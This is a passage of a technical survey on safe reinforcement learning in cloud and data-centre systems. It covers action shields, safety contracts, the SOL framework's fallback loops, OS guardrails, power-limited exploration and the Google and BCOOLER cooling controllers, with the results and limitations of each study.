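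Alshiekh and colleagues also let the agent submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield executes the first safe one. In one of their grid mazes, an agent found the best route only if it ranked three actions and received no penalty for unsafe ones. Shielded agents that proposed a single action or were penalized settled on worse routes.

### A shield that raises the price

The GPU cloud's shield corrects the agent's proposals after the agent makes them. The drainability condition gives the safe prices directly, so the shield does not need to solve a game. It cautiously estimates capacity as the smaller of the number of GPUs active now and the number that will be active one period later. It then finds the lowest price at which Λ₀(P) is at most 95% of what those GPUs can complete. If the agent proposes a lower price, the shield raises it to that level and does not change the capacity target.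 If no allowed price is high enough, the shield takes an emergency action and sets both the price and the capacity target to their maximums.

Suppose two GPUs are active, none are on order, and the agent proposes a price of 2 and a target of zero GPUs. The cluster shuts down a fifth of its surplus per period, so 1.6 GPUs remain after this step. They complete 1.28 units, and the shield raises the price to 3.26. If the agent repeats its proposal, the price climbs every period. In the sixth period even a price of 6 is too low, and the emergency action orders new GPUs. Until then, tenants pay higher prices because of the agent's mistake.

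Yan and colleagues prove that if the shield finds a safe price and only patient tenants remain, the backlog falls by at least 5% of the estimated capacity per period. The proof does not cover the emergency action. If the cluster starts with no active GPUs, for example, two periods pass before enough are running, and the backlog grows in the meantime.

### Training with and without the shield

Yan and colleagues trained one agent with the shield and one without it, using Q-learning for 8,000 episodes of 200 steps. The share of actions the agents chose at random fell from 100% to 5% over the first 80% of training. In regular tests during training, the shield reduced the number of unsafe steps to zero. The shielded policy had an average return of 339.04, compared with 30.64 for the unshielded one.

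The count of zero unsafe steps is weaker evidence than it seems, because a step is counted as unsafe when it violates the condition the shield enforces. Crashes are a more independent measure. An episode crashes when the backlog reaches 50 units, which happened often without the shield and much less often with it.

Yan and colleagues then tested both policies in a burst of demand that neither had been trained on, tripling every tenant's w for thirty periods. The unshielded policy kept the price too low, and its backlog rose towards the limit. The shield raised the price, which kept the backlog bounded, and the cluster returned to normal after the burst.

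However, the shield received the tripled values of w as soon as the burst began, whereas a real platform would have to infer them from what tenants submit. With the old values and four active GPUs, the shield would have allowed a price of 1.58, and the patient tenants would have submitted about 10 units per period, more than three times what the cluster can complete. If w had quadrupled instead of tripling, the patient tenants would have submitted more work than four GPUs can complete even at the highest price, and no shield could have drained the backlog.

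The simulation contains no randomness, and Yan and colleagues acknowledge that random arrivals would require a probabilistic guarantee. Their proofs also assume that tenants react only to the current price and delay, so the proofs do not cover tenants who hold back work until the price falls.

### When the shield's model is wrong

Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the main downside of shielding. They also consider it unavoidable, because if an action's safety depends on the state, there is no other way to determine which actions to allow.

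In the GPU cluster, the shield's protection can depend heavily on the model's accuracy. Yan and colleagues expect the 5% safety margin to cover moderate errors in the estimated demand. With two GPUs, the shield allows any price of 2.77 or more. If the patient tenants' true values of w are 4% higher than the estimates, their demand at that price matches capacity. If they are 10% higher, a long backlog grows by 0.12 units per period even though every action passes the shield's test. A wider margin would cover larger errors, but tenants would always pay higher prices.

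*Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises existing shields for relying on a fixed model and assuming it is correct. One remedy is a shield whose guarantee covers every model in a given set, as defined in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026). This helps only if the set includes the real system, and a larger set generally leaves the agent fewer actions.

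Another remedy is to update the model during use. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps adapting the shield to new data. But to collect that data, the agent may have to try actions that the current shield forbids, so safety and exploration conflict again.

A shield also needs information about the current state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) presents a shield for agents that observe only part of that state. The shield tracks every state the system could be in, given the observations so far, and permits only actions that are safe in all of them. Its model must include every transition that is possible in the real system, but does not need their probabilities.

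Carr and colleagues tested the shield in six simulated navigation tasks. On average, unshielded agents violated the safety rule in 3,153 of 5,000 training episodes, and shielded agents never did. When the team switched the shield off abruptly after 1,000 episodes, the agents committed 1,867 violations. Phasing it out reduced this number to 27. An agent trained with a shield therefore may not have learned to be safe without it.

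When sensors misread the state, the safety guarantee becomes weaker. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) gives a guarantee that holds only with a certain probability and over a limited number of steps.

Even a shield with a correct model can reduce performance. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) points out that a shield that intervenes at the last moment may choose a poor action, make the system oscillate at the edge of the safe region or leave it stuck there. The paper's shield simulates several steps ahead, including its future corrections, and uses the result to choose among the safe actions. In the paper's grid worlds, looking a few steps ahead could be enough to find the best path.

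### Tuning a scheduler's weights

Designers can instead keep the learner from making individual decisions. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on clusters, assigns each job in two steps. Filters first remove the machines that cannot run the job, such as those with too little memory. Scoring functions then rate the remaining machines, for example by how full they are, and the job goes to the machine with the highest weighted total score.

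*Agentic-Kube* (2026) filters machines by processor and memory capacity and lets learning agents choose among those that pass. *Learning to Score* (Asenov, Deng and colleagues, 2026) limits the learner much more tightly. It leaves the filters and scoring functions in place and uses reinforcement learning only to set the weights of eight scoring functions.

For each cluster and workload, the agent tests the default weights and then four other sets, running each for 100 simulated seconds. The reward is the percentage by which the best set improves on the default. Performance combines how long functions run, how long they wait and how many requests succeed. In conditions similar to training, the agent improved performance by 33% over the default weights and by 20% over the best conventional search method. In unfamiliar and larger clusters, the gains were 20% and 6%. Tuning made little difference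 when the cluster was uniform and ran only a few functions.

These results include only the best of the five sets, so they cannot be worse than the default. On a live cluster, users would also experience the other trials. The filters rule out impossible placements but not bad ones. For instance, Asenov and colleagues note that packing jobs tightly can make them compete for the network and disks.

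The narrow action space may also reduce performance. Asenov and colleagues accept that an agent that replaced the scheduler entirely could achieve an impressive gain, but they are concerned about the safety of running one in production. They compare their method only with other ways of choosing weights, so the size of any loss remains unknown.

### A safety contract for any program

*HELIOS* (Ding and Wang, 2026) limits the policy in another way, although it does not use reinforcement learning. Ding and Wang had a language model write policies as short Python programs. They scored each program in a simulator and gave the results to the language model, which wrote new versions. After 19 programs, they kept the best one, which runs without the language model. The safeguard around this program is relevant here because it would work equally well for a learned policy.

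The program places 200 services on machines from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It can use *spot* machines, which are cheap but which the provider can take back at any time. About 30% of the services are premium, and failures there cost ten times as much. Every five minutes the program proposes placements and moves, and a fixed layer of code enforces a four-part contract:

- No premium service goes on a spot machine.
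- At most 5% of the services move in one step.
- Every new placement fits within the machine's unreserved capacity.
- The control loop finishes the step even if the program crashes.

The proof is short because the program cannot break the contract. The layer removes forbidden machines before the program ranks the others. The layer also counts the moves itself and treats a crash as an empty proposal.

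Ding and Wang tested the contract by making providers take back spot machines ten times as often. With the layer, premium services missed their service level 0.17% of the time. Without the layer, they missed it 97.68% of the time because the program had put them on spot machines and kept moving services around.

Under normal conditions, however, removing the layer cut the three-day bill from $731 to $219 and raised premium violations only from 0.17% to 0.18%, so an operator who looked only at normal days would have good reason to switch it off. Ding and Wang removed all the limits at once, so the test does not show which of them prevented the collapse. They had also selected the program with the limits in place, and a program selected without them might have performed better in the test.

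The contract does not guarantee a level of service. One of the rejected programs kept moving services away from lightly loaded machines. It made 2,052 moves and left services down or overloaded 61% of the time without violating the contract. In the simulator the only result was a bad score, but on a live system this would have been a serious outage.

Ding and Wang also trained a reinforcement learning agent behind the same layer to choose among 18 settings of the best program every half hour. The agent learned to avoid spot machines entirely, and its bill in the main test was $1,575, compared with $723 for HELIOS. Ding and Wang attribute this to exploration, in which changing settings triggered waves of moves with delayed penalties, teaching the agent that any use of spot machines was dangerous. So a small action space and a strict safeguard did not make learning easy. All of these figures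 come from simulation, and the lifetimes of Microsoft's and Google's spot machines are assumptions.

### What companies let learners control

Companies that use reinforcement learning in production also give it a narrow role, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026). At YouTube, a learned policy nominates some of the candidate videos, and a separate model ranks them. Meta uses learning to tune the parameters of an existing bidding rule and deploys only the tuned rule. The ride-hailing company DiDi assigns drivers every two seconds with a conventional matching method that uses the learner's estimates of long-run value. In the video compression system MuZero-RC, the learner controls a single setting.

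The gains over the existing systems are typically 1% or 2%. Rawat explains that these systems were already good, and that even a small percentage can be valuable at such a scale. But the survey cannot show that narrow roles cause success, because few deployments are adequately documented and companies have little reason to publish their failures. The survey also does not show what a learner with broader control would have achieved.

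A company may not be able to answer that question from past records either. Rawat simulated a shop that sets discounts and used its records to rank six pricing policies whose true value was known. When the records came from random discounts, one standard method of estimating a policy's value ranked the six no better than chance, with a rank correlation of −0.04. With records from the shop's existing pricing rule, the correlation was −0.33. It reached 0.70 only with records from seven different past policies, because together these had put the market in many more of the states that the six policies would reach. A company that has always used one pricing rule therefore has little basis for judging a very different one before trying it on customers.

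## Server agents that keep working when their model fails

An agent on a cloud server may have no old records to learn from, because it must learn how a customer's program behaves while that program is running. *SOL* (Wang, Crankshaw and colleagues, 2022) presents a framework from Microsoft for building such agents so that a faulty model does little harm.

Every server in a cloud platform runs node agents, small management programs that work alongside customers' virtual machines (VMs, simulated computers that share one physical server). Their tasks include capping power, assigning memory and watching for faults. Microsoft's Azure cloud had 77 of them, and none learned on the server itself. Wang and colleagues estimate that 27 could benefit from learning there.

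Server agents cannot easily use a model that runs elsewhere. Some predictions cover only the next 25 milliseconds and would be out of date on arrival. The measurements are also too bulky to send. Checking every 300 milliseconds which parts of a single 16-gigabyte VM's memory are in use produces 100 megabytes of data a minute. But a model that learns on the server starts learning only once the customer's program is running, so nobody can test the trained model beforehand.

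### Four kinds of failure

Wang and colleagues designed SOL around four problems:

- *Bad data.* A driver may have the wrong settings, or a counter may mean something different on a newer processor. The model will usually go on learning from the faulty numbers.
- *An inaccurate model.* Some programs change their behaviour at random, and no model can predict them.
- *Delayed predictions.* Node agents have lower priority than customers' programs and strict limits, such as 1% of the processor and 200 megabytes of memory. On a busy server an agent may stall and then act on old information.
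- *Harm to the server or its customers.* This can happen even if the data, model and timing are all sound. A server that is already short of power, for instance, leaves little room for an agent to experiment.

### Separate loops for predicting and acting

An agent built with SOL has two loops that run independently. The *model loop* learns and predicts:

1. It collects readings and passes each one to a validation function. Only readings that pass reach the model.
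2. Once it has enough valid readings, it updates the model and makes a prediction, which carries an expiry time.
3. If it does not get enough valid readings in time, it skips the update and issues a default prediction. This comes from a cautious rule that the developer writes, much like a fallback policy.
4. Every few rounds, an assessment function tests the model's accuracy. If the model fails, SOL withholds its predictions and issues default ones, but training continues so that the model can recover.

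The *actuator loop* changes the server's settings. It waits for a prediction up to a set time limit, then acts even if none has arrived. If it has no prediction, or only an out-of-date one, it takes a safe action that the developer has chosen in advance. Default predictions also expire, since they depend on recent measurements.

The actuator loop also runs an end-to-end check, which measures the effect on customers or the server regardless of the model's state. If the check fails, a mitigation function undoes as much of the damage as it can, and the actuator stops making changes until the check passes again.

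Training a model takes far more computing time than changing a setting. If one loop did both, a stall during training would leave the agent's last decision in force. With two loops, the actuator can usually switch to a safe setting even if training stalls. But the loops share one process, and a crash can stop both, so every agent needs a clean-up function that stops it and restores the server's normal settings. Azure's engineers can call this function at any time, even repeatedly, without knowing how the agent works.

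SOL supplies the structure and scheduling, but developers write the checks and choose the thresholds. The framework would accept an assessment function that always reports success, even though such a function would provide no protection.

### One second of the overclocking agent

The SmartOverclock agent sets the speed of a VM's processor cores. Overclocking, which means running a processor above its normal frequency, speeds up some programs but uses more power and can shorten the hardware's life. A program that mostly waits for a disk gains almost nothing from it. The agent has no access to the inside of the VM, so it relies on the number of instructions the cores complete per second.

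In the experiments, the agent could choose a frequency of 1.5 (normal), 1.9 or 2.3 gigahertz (GHz). Suppose a VM is running at 2.3 GHz. Over the next second, the model loop reads the processor's counters every 100 milliseconds. It discards impossible values, such as an instruction rate higher than the maximum frequency multiplied by the most instructions a core can complete per cycle. It then calculates the new state s′ and the reward r from the remaining readings and the current frequency.

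The agent then uses Q-learning to adjust Q(s, a), its estimate of the return from the frequency a it has just tried in state s:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ],

where η, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the adjustment. For example, take an old estimate of 5, a reward of 2, a best estimate of 5 in the new state, γ = 0.9 and η = 0.1. The bracket is 2 + 4.5 − 5 = 1.5, so the estimate rises to 5.15.

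For the next second, the agent picks the frequency with the highest estimate 90% of the time and explores by picking a random frequency 10% of the time. If the random pick is equally likely to be any of the three frequencies, even an agent with a perfect model needlessly overclocks a disk-bound program for about seven seconds in every hundred.

Safeguards can overrule the model's choice of clock speed. The assessment function compares the reward earned while overclocking with the reward expected at 1.5 GHz, and averages the difference over ten seconds. If the average is too low, the default prediction of 1.5 GHz replaces the model's choice. The random trials continue so that the agent can detect when overclocking becomes worthwhile again. Separately, the actuator returns the cores to 1.5 GHz if it goes five seconds without a valid prediction.

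The end-to-end check uses the fraction of processor cycles in which the cores do useful work:

α = (active cycles − stalled cycles) / total cycles.

If the cores are active in 90 of 100 cycles but spend 60 of those waiting for data, α is 0.3. The check computes the 90th percentile of α over the past 100 seconds and stops overclocking when this is below a threshold. α therefore has to be low for about 90 of those seconds before overclocking stops, but roughly 10 busy seconds are enough to allow it again. This works for a VM that sits idle for half an hour, but it doesn't stop overclocking for a program that is busy for 20 seconds in every 100 and wastes power in between.

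The check works without the model, but both use the processor's counters. A fault that gave all the counters wrong but plausible values could make both wrong.

### What happened when the agent failed

Wang and colleagues broke the overclocking agent in several ways and compared the results with and without the relevant safeguard:

| Injected failure | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
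| 5% of instruction readings out of range | 17% loss of performance | No loss |
| Model always picks 2.3 GHz for a disk-bound program | 268% more power | 18% more power |
| Predictions stop for 30 seconds as a program goes idle | 36% more power | 3% more power |

A 5% rate of bad readings can do so much harm partly because each decision uses several readings. With ten readings a second and independent errors, about 40% of seconds contain at least one bad value. Validation removes these values but needs enough good ones. If too many readings are bad, the model stops predicting and the actuator's time limit returns the cores to their normal speed.

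The broken model caused problems for only some programs. A busy key-value store, which answers large numbers of small data requests, always benefits from the highest frequency, so an agent that always chose that frequency did well. An operator watching only that program would have seen no sign of the fault.

When all its parts worked, the agent performed almost as well as constant overclocking. A program that received a batch of work every 100 seconds ran 13% faster at a fixed 2.3 GHz than under the agent's control, but used twice as much power.

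These results come from one server, and Wang and colleagues chose the failures themselves. The bad readings lay outside the possible range, which is what the validation function checks. Readings from a counter that drifted slowly within that range, as sensors in buildings often do, would pass the check. The experiment also only imitated overclocking, since the agent never ran the processor above 2.3 GHz and it could run at up to 2.6 GHz. It therefore measured wasted power but could not show an effect on the hardware's lifetime.

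### Why an end-to-end check can be too late

The other two agents built with SOL show more clearly what the checks on data and accuracy add, although neither is a full reinforcement learning agent. SmartHarvest uses a classifier, which learns to predict a category from examples. SmartMemory uses a multi-armed bandit, which learns from rewards which option is best but does not plan for how its choices change later states.

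*SmartHarvest* (Wang, Arya and colleagues, 2021) introduced the first of these agents to lend a VM's idle cores to other work. Every 25 milliseconds, the agent predicts how many cores the VM will need and lends out the rest. Suppose it has lent out four of a VM's eight cores and the VM is using all four that remain. The VM may need exactly four, or it may need seven. If it needs seven but the agent records four, the agent will lend out the other four again. The VM's usage will then still be capped at four, which will seem to confirm the mistake.

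The validation function therefore discards readings from periods when the VM used every core it had. Without this rule, the slowest 1% of the VM's responses took up to 40% longer. With it, the increase was well below 10%. The VM also slowed down if predictions stopped for a second just as its demand rose. An agent that waited for the model kept the borrowed cores and lengthened these slow responses by up to 30%, while an actuator with its own time limit soon returned the cores.

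The original SmartHarvest had an end-to-end check that measured how long the VM's work waited for a core. Wang and colleagues added a test of the model's accuracy, because the customer has already lost performance by the time the waits are long. The SOL version, with all the safeguards, took 1,990 lines of code, compared with 1,900 for the original.

SmartMemory divides a VM's memory between a fast tier and a cheaper, slower one. The aim is for at least 80% of memory accesses to go to the fast tier. Checking which regions a program uses slows the program down, so the agent learns how often to check each two-megabyte region. If it checks a busy region too seldom, it underestimates the region's use and may move it to the slow tier.

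The agent checks a random tenth of the regions at the highest rate to estimate how many accesses its usual schedule misses. If the schedule misses more than 25%, the agent switches to default predictions, which allow only the least-used 5% of regions to move to the slow tier. The end-to-end check measures the share of accesses that go to the slow tier. When that share exceeds 20%, the agent brings back the 100 busiest regions in that tier.

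Wang and colleagues tested the agent on a program that repeatedly ran for 150 seconds and slept for 80, which made its memory use hard to learn. The agent met its objective 66% of the time without safeguards and 90% of the time with all of them. They give no percentage for the end-to-end check alone, but they show how it performed over time. The check corrected two early violations immediately. At about 800 seconds, when the model had been inaccurate for several rounds, the check took minutes to restore normal service. One likely reason is that the agent was using the same poor estimates to decide which regions to bring back. The accuracy test avoided that violation by keeping the model's predictions from reaching the actuator.

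### Guardrails that cover several policies

Each of SOL's checks belongs to a single agent. Saxena and colleagues object that such checks miss properties that depend on several agents at once, such as whether every program gets a fair share of the processor. They also consider SOL laborious because developers have to write each check as separate code.

Their alternative for operating systems is a *guardrail*, a short statement of a property and of what to do if the system violates it. Software would translate the statement into a monitor inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. Saxena and colleagues list six kinds of property:

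- *Inputs:* they should resemble the training data.
- *Outputs:* they should stay within legal bounds, and small changes in the input should not cause large changes in the output.
- *Behaviour:* decisions should be good enough, should save more time than they take to compute, and should keep the system fair and responsive. One such rule might be that no task ready to run waits more than 100 milliseconds.

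A guardrail has a rule and a trigger, which is either a timer or a call to a particular function. Developers can therefore change how often the system checks the rule without rewriting it. When a violation occurs, the guardrail can record it, replace the learned policy with a known safe one, start retraining, lower the priority of some tasks, or even end them.

The team tried the idea on LinnOS, a model that predicts whether a storage drive will respond to a request quickly. If the model predicts a slow response, the system sends the request to another drive with the same data. The guardrail checks once a second whether the model has wrongly sent more than 5% of requests to a slow drive, and switches the model off if so. In the trial, average response times fell after the guardrail switched the model off. This one trial shows that a guardrail can help, but it doesn't test guardrails with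 several policies, the case they were proposed for. The rule used in the trial also has no step for switching the model back on, whereas SOL lets a model return after it recovers.

Some corrective actions bring new risks. Ending a low-priority task to relieve the system harms a user who may have had nothing to do with the problem. A malicious program could deliberately feed the system unusual inputs to make it retrain repeatedly. Several guardrails might also trigger each other. One could give a waiting task more processor time and slow another task past its limit, and a second guardrail could then reverse the change. Saxena and colleagues leave this problem open.

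The team prefers monitoring to shields and proofs because an accurate model of an operating system is hard to build, and the real system may differ from the model. But a monitor has to recognise a bad decision, which can also be difficult. In its 2026 article for SIGOPS, the team points out that people can often spot a chatbot's mistake, whereas a wrong decision deep inside an operating system may go unnoticed. The team still describes such monitors there as a direction for research.

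### Exploring under a power limit

SOL's overclocking agent explores by choosing at random among three frequencies. Random choice becomes much riskier when an agent controls many settings and must keep to a power limit. *SCOPE* (Kim, Pervaiz and colleagues, 2022) studies a controller with 1,920 combinations of processor frequency, number of cores and other settings. This controller also has to try new actions on a running system, although it does not use reinforcement learning.

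Records from other programs are a poor guide to which settings are safe. Kim and colleagues found settings that kept one data-processing program under the power limit, but another program broke the limit 32 times with those settings. Even the same program broke it 20 times when it received different data of the same size.

SCOPE therefore learns afresh during each run. It begins with a setting that the operator knows to be safe and measures power every second. After each measurement period, or immediately after a violation, it fits one statistical model of power use and another of performance. If xˢ is the most recent safe setting, the candidates for the next step are the untried settings x with

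‖x − xˢ‖ ≤ γ,

where the left side is the distance between the two settings. (Here γ is a distance, not the discount factor.) From the candidates whose predicted power is below the limit, SCOPE picks the one with the best predicted performance. If there are none, it picks the candidate with the lowest predicted power.

A smaller γ is not always safer, even though small changes of settings usually cause small changes in power and so should keep mistakes small. Kim and colleagues scaled each setting to a range of length 1, so switching the second processor on or off is a step of 1. SCOPE could never make that step with γ = 0.5, and 3.04% of measurements broke the limit. Raising γ to 1 allowed the step, and the rate fell to 0.93%. Programs also slowed, from 1.75 to 1.60 times their speed with the fixed starting setting.

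The team tested SCOPE on twelve data-processing programs. It exceeded the power limit far less often than the other methods, but some of the comparisons unfairly favored it. Intel's built-in power limiter, which adjusts only frequencies and could not bring power below the two strictest limits, exceeded the limit 54 times as often. A fairer comparison was with a model that already had measurements of half of all the settings, taken with the same program and data. That model exceeded the limit 3.6 times as often as SCOPE because it did not update during the run.

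SCOPE's predictions were still unreliable. At the end of the runs, about a third of the settings it classed as safe would have broken the limit. Without the distance rule, the share was two thirds and the violations were larger. SCOPE also doesn't account for uncertainty in its power model, and after a violation it moves to another untried setting instead of returning to the last safe one. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that it has no formal guarantee, but argue that this is acceptable because power systems in large data centres can absorb rare, small violations. The method would therefore not suit a limit that must never be broken.

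Another solution is to explore on separate machines. *K8S Power Irrigation* (2026) trains a reinforcement learning agent to set processor frequencies for small cloud services. The agent needs thousands of trials, and each trial on a live machine takes several seconds to show its effect. The researchers therefore run each new combination of state and action once on a test machine, measure it for five minutes and store the result. Many copies of the agent can then learn from the stored results without experimenting on a customer's server. But the agent learns only about the services and conditions on the test machine, so unfamiliar conditions remain a problem.

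### Overclocking in a production data centre

Microsoft later built a cluster for overclocking customers' programs in a production data centre, though its controller does not use Q-learning. In *SmartOClock*, Stojkovic, Misra and colleagues (2024) doubt that a platform can tell when overclocking helps from processor counters alone. In their tests, some services tolerated heavy processor use, while others missed their service-level objective even under light use. They therefore ask each program's owners to specify when it needs more speed, such as when its response time passes a threshold.

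Wang and colleagues tested SOL on one server because they considered agents on different servers independent. Agents that overclock are not quite independent, because the servers in a rack share a power supply. If the servers together draw too much power, a safety mechanism slows them down, which also slows VMs that did not request overclocking. In a simulation based on records from Microsoft's data centres, Stojkovic and colleagues granted every request to overclock. On the racks that used the most power, this set off the mechanism 119 times as often as a controller with perfect information did. Each time, VMs that were not overclocked lost 34% of their speed on average.

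SmartOClock sets each server's power budget based on past use. Suppose a rack can supply 1,300 watts, and at nine in the morning server X normally uses 400 and server Y uses 300, which leaves 600 watts. If Y usually needs twice as much extra power for overclocking as X, then Y gets 400 of the remaining watts and X gets 200. SmartOClock predicts normal use by taking the median for that time of day over the previous week's working days. This was more accurate than using a detailed copy of the previous week, which repeated any unusual events.

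Since predictions can be wrong, a server may explore beyond its budget, but only in small steps. For example, it adds 20 watts and waits 30 seconds. When the rack reaches 95% of its limit, all exploring servers receive a warning, go back one step and wait longer before trying again. If the safety mechanism activates anyway, they return to their original budgets.

The simulation shows what each part contributes on the racks that used the most power:

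| Design | Successful requests to overclock | Safety slowdowns, relative to perfect information |
|---|---|---|
| Budgets without exploration | 72% | 5.5 times |
| Exploration without warnings | 81% | 27.4 times |
| Exploration with warnings | 89% | 6.3 times |

Exploration thus allowed many more requests at little extra risk, provided that servers received a warning before they reached the limit.

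Processor wear needs a different safeguard. Stojkovic and colleagues calculate that overclocking half the time would use up five years of a processor's life in less than one year. An agent that decides every second and discounts later rewards would give almost no weight to damage that far away. SmartOClock gives each core a fixed allowance of overclocking time, such as 10%. When it predicts that the allowance or the power will soon run out, it signals the program's owner to start more VMs. In a test on 36 servers with reduced allowances, programs missed their objectives 5% to 7% of the time when the extra VMs started only after the problem appeared, and never when they started in response to the prediction.

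The production cluster has 56 servers in two racks. At its busiest, one Microsoft service used 23% less of its processors' capacity with overclocking than without. But the cluster did not yet coordinate power between servers, and Microsoft gave its racks enough power to avoid safety slowdowns. So the evidence that SmartOClock can share a tight power limit safely comes from the smaller test and the simulation.

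## Cooling plants that filter actions against predicted violations

The servers in a data centre share a cooling system, so if its controller cools too little, all the servers in a room get hotter, no matter whose programs they are running. In 2018 Google reported that a learned controller was running the cooling in several of its data centres. The controller predicts what each possible action would do and discards the actions that look unsafe. BCOOLER, a related controller for other buildings, shows in detail how this kind of filter works and how it can fail.

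### Google's controller of 2018

From 2016, a learned system recommended cooling settings to Google's operators, who checked them and made the changes by hand. The operators found this too much work and asked for automatic control, according to *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018). In the automatic version, a program in the cloud receives readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature. The program then picks the lowest-energy combination that meets its safety constraints.

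Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards:

- The program estimates its uncertainty about each action and drops the actions it is unsure of.
- It checks its choice against the operators' constraints, and the control system at the data centre then checks the instruction again against its own.
- It monitors the plant continuously for violations.
- If a violation occurs, control passes automatically to a neutral state.
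- These transfers are smooth, so that the plant does not change abruptly.
- The cloud program and the plant stay in constant communication.
- Conventional rules serve as the fallback policy.
- Operators can override the program at any time.

The second check protects the plant from faults in the cloud program, because the local system can reject an instruction regardless of why it was sent. Google also limited the program to a narrower range of settings than the plant allows, and accepted smaller savings as a result.

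The plants used 12% less energy per unit of cooling than their historical level when automatic control began, and about 30% less nine months later. Because this comparison is with the plants' own past, other changes to the plants may account for some of the gain. The announcement does not include counts of violations or of transfers to the fallback policy.

It is also unclear how much the system used reinforcement learning, and Rawat declines to count it without a primary source for this. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) comes close to being one, since it describes BCOOLER's core algorithm as similar to the one in Google's data centres. *Data Center Cooling using Model-predictive Control* (Lu, Ryu and colleagues, 2018), on separate work at Google, describes a reinforcement learning agent that learned to regulate a server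 floor within a few hours.

### Limits on actions and limits on what follows

DeepMind and Google tested BCOOLER with Trane, which provides building-management systems. BCOOLER controls a chiller plant, in which chillers cool the water that circulates through a building, cooling towers release the heat outdoors, and pumps move the water. Every five minutes it reads 50 measurements and chooses 12 settings, including the water temperature for each of three chillers, between 40 and 52°F (4 and 11°C), and the numbers of towers and pumps in use. The reward is the negative of the energy the plant uses in those five minutes.

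Luo and colleagues gave the agent 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on later observations. For example, an action constraint might cap a chiller's temperature setting at 42°F, and an observation constraint might require a sensor reading in the main water pipe to stay at or below 45°F for the next fifteen minutes.

Only constraints on actions can be guaranteed. The program can compare each setting with the limit before sending it, so it never sends a forbidden one. The temperature in the pipe depends on the weather, the number of people in the building and the condition of the equipment as well as the setting, so the program has to predict it, and the prediction may be wrong. An earlier action may also have made a violation unavoidable by the time the program predicts it.

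Restricting an agent's actions may not guarantee a safe outcome. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) tested a learned heating controller in an occupied house, with a fixed rule that prohibited thermostat settings below 17°C. According to the paper, this rule kept the house from reaching unsafe temperatures whatever the policy chose. But the rule limits only the thermostat setting, so the house stays warm only if the heating works and is powerful enough for the weather.

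Luo and colleagues could have put the 24 observation constraints into the reward as penalties, since the building managers tolerated small violations. But they found it very hard to get specific penalty values from the managers, so they handled energy and the constraints separately.

### How BCOOLER chooses an action

Each decision has four steps:

1. *Generate candidates.* Even a coarse grid gives about 10 million combinations of settings. The program builds combinations one setting at a time and drops those that violate an action constraint before it adds the next setting. Most of the values it tries are close to the current ones. It keeps at most about 100,000 combinations, chosen at random if there are more.
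2. *Predict.* Ten neural networks predict the plant's average power over the next fifteen minutes and the highest or lowest value that each constrained sensor will reach. The networks have the same structure but start from different random weights and receive the training data in a different order. Such a group is called an ensemble. The program calculates the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of its ten predictions.
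3. *Filter.* For a sensor with upper limit u, the program keeps a candidate only if μ + ασ ≤ u. Luo and colleagues set α to 1.
4. *Choose.* In 95% of decisions, the program takes the remaining candidate with the lowest predicted power plus σ. In the other 5% it explores by choosing at random, with a preference for candidates whose predicted power minus σ is low.

Suppose the limit is 45°F and three candidates satisfy all the constraints on actions:

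| Candidate | Predicted peak temperature (°F) | Temperature plus σ | Predicted power (kW) | σ of the power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 44.2 | 44.5 | 400 | 10 |
| B | 44.6 | 45.2 | 380 | 10 |
| C | 43.8 | 44.2 | 395 | 30 |

Candidate B needs the least power, and its predicted temperature is below the limit. But the networks' predictions of that temperature differ by 0.6 degrees, which takes the sum to 45.2, so the program discards B. When it is not exploring, the program compares 410 for A with 425 for C and picks A. When it is exploring, it compares 390 with 365 and is more likely to pick C, because C might save a lot of energy. The filter applies in both cases, so the program explores only actions that pass the temperature test.

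A margin of one standard deviation is thin. If prediction errors were normally distributed with that standard deviation, an action at the edge of the filter would break the limit about 16% of the time. Warmer water generally takes less energy to produce, so the candidates that use the least energy tend to be near the edge. Choosing the lowest-energy candidate from many thousands also favours those whose temperature the networks underestimate. Because all ten networks are trained on the same data, their predictions can be similar and still be wrong.

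The filter also looks only fifteen minutes ahead, whereas chillers must not switch on or off more than once every two hours. Stopping a chiller safely requires predicting that the others will provide enough cooling for the next two hours. Luo and colleagues therefore left the number of running chillers to hand-written rules and used the learned model to choose the other settings.

### Two trials in working buildings

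Luo and colleagues tested BCOOLER for three months at each of two cooling plants, one serving several buildings on a university campus and the other a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. BCOOLER and Trane's rule-based controller alternated daily. The team discarded data from the two hours after each change of controller and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads.

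BCOOLER used 9% less energy than the rule-based controller on the campus and 13% less in the mixed-use complex. This comparison is more convincing than Google's in 2018 because both controllers ran the same plant in the same season. The engineers had also tuned the rule-based controller before the trial, which made it harder to beat. Savings were larger in cool weather and at low load. When the plant was near full capacity, the agent had fewer options for running it.

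BCOOLER met the observation constraints most of the time, about as often as the rule-based controller did. A building manager might reasonably apply that standard, but it is far from zero violations. The comparison also covers BCOOLER together with its fallback policy, which returned the plant to the rule-based controller if BCOOLER broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount or if staff were uneasy about its decisions. A person then had to flip a switch before BCOOLER could resume, whereas Mao's load balancer hands back control automatically.

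The three-month trials were too short to show which safeguards mattered. Testing one would have required running two versions of BCOOLER until both had operated in a wide range of weather and loads. The trials therefore do not show how many violations the filter prevented or whether a larger α would have been better.

### Limits that leave no action

Building managers could easily tell whether a situation was acceptable, but had never had to write down every limit in advance. One temperature limit was a nested formula with six other quantities, some of which changed over time.

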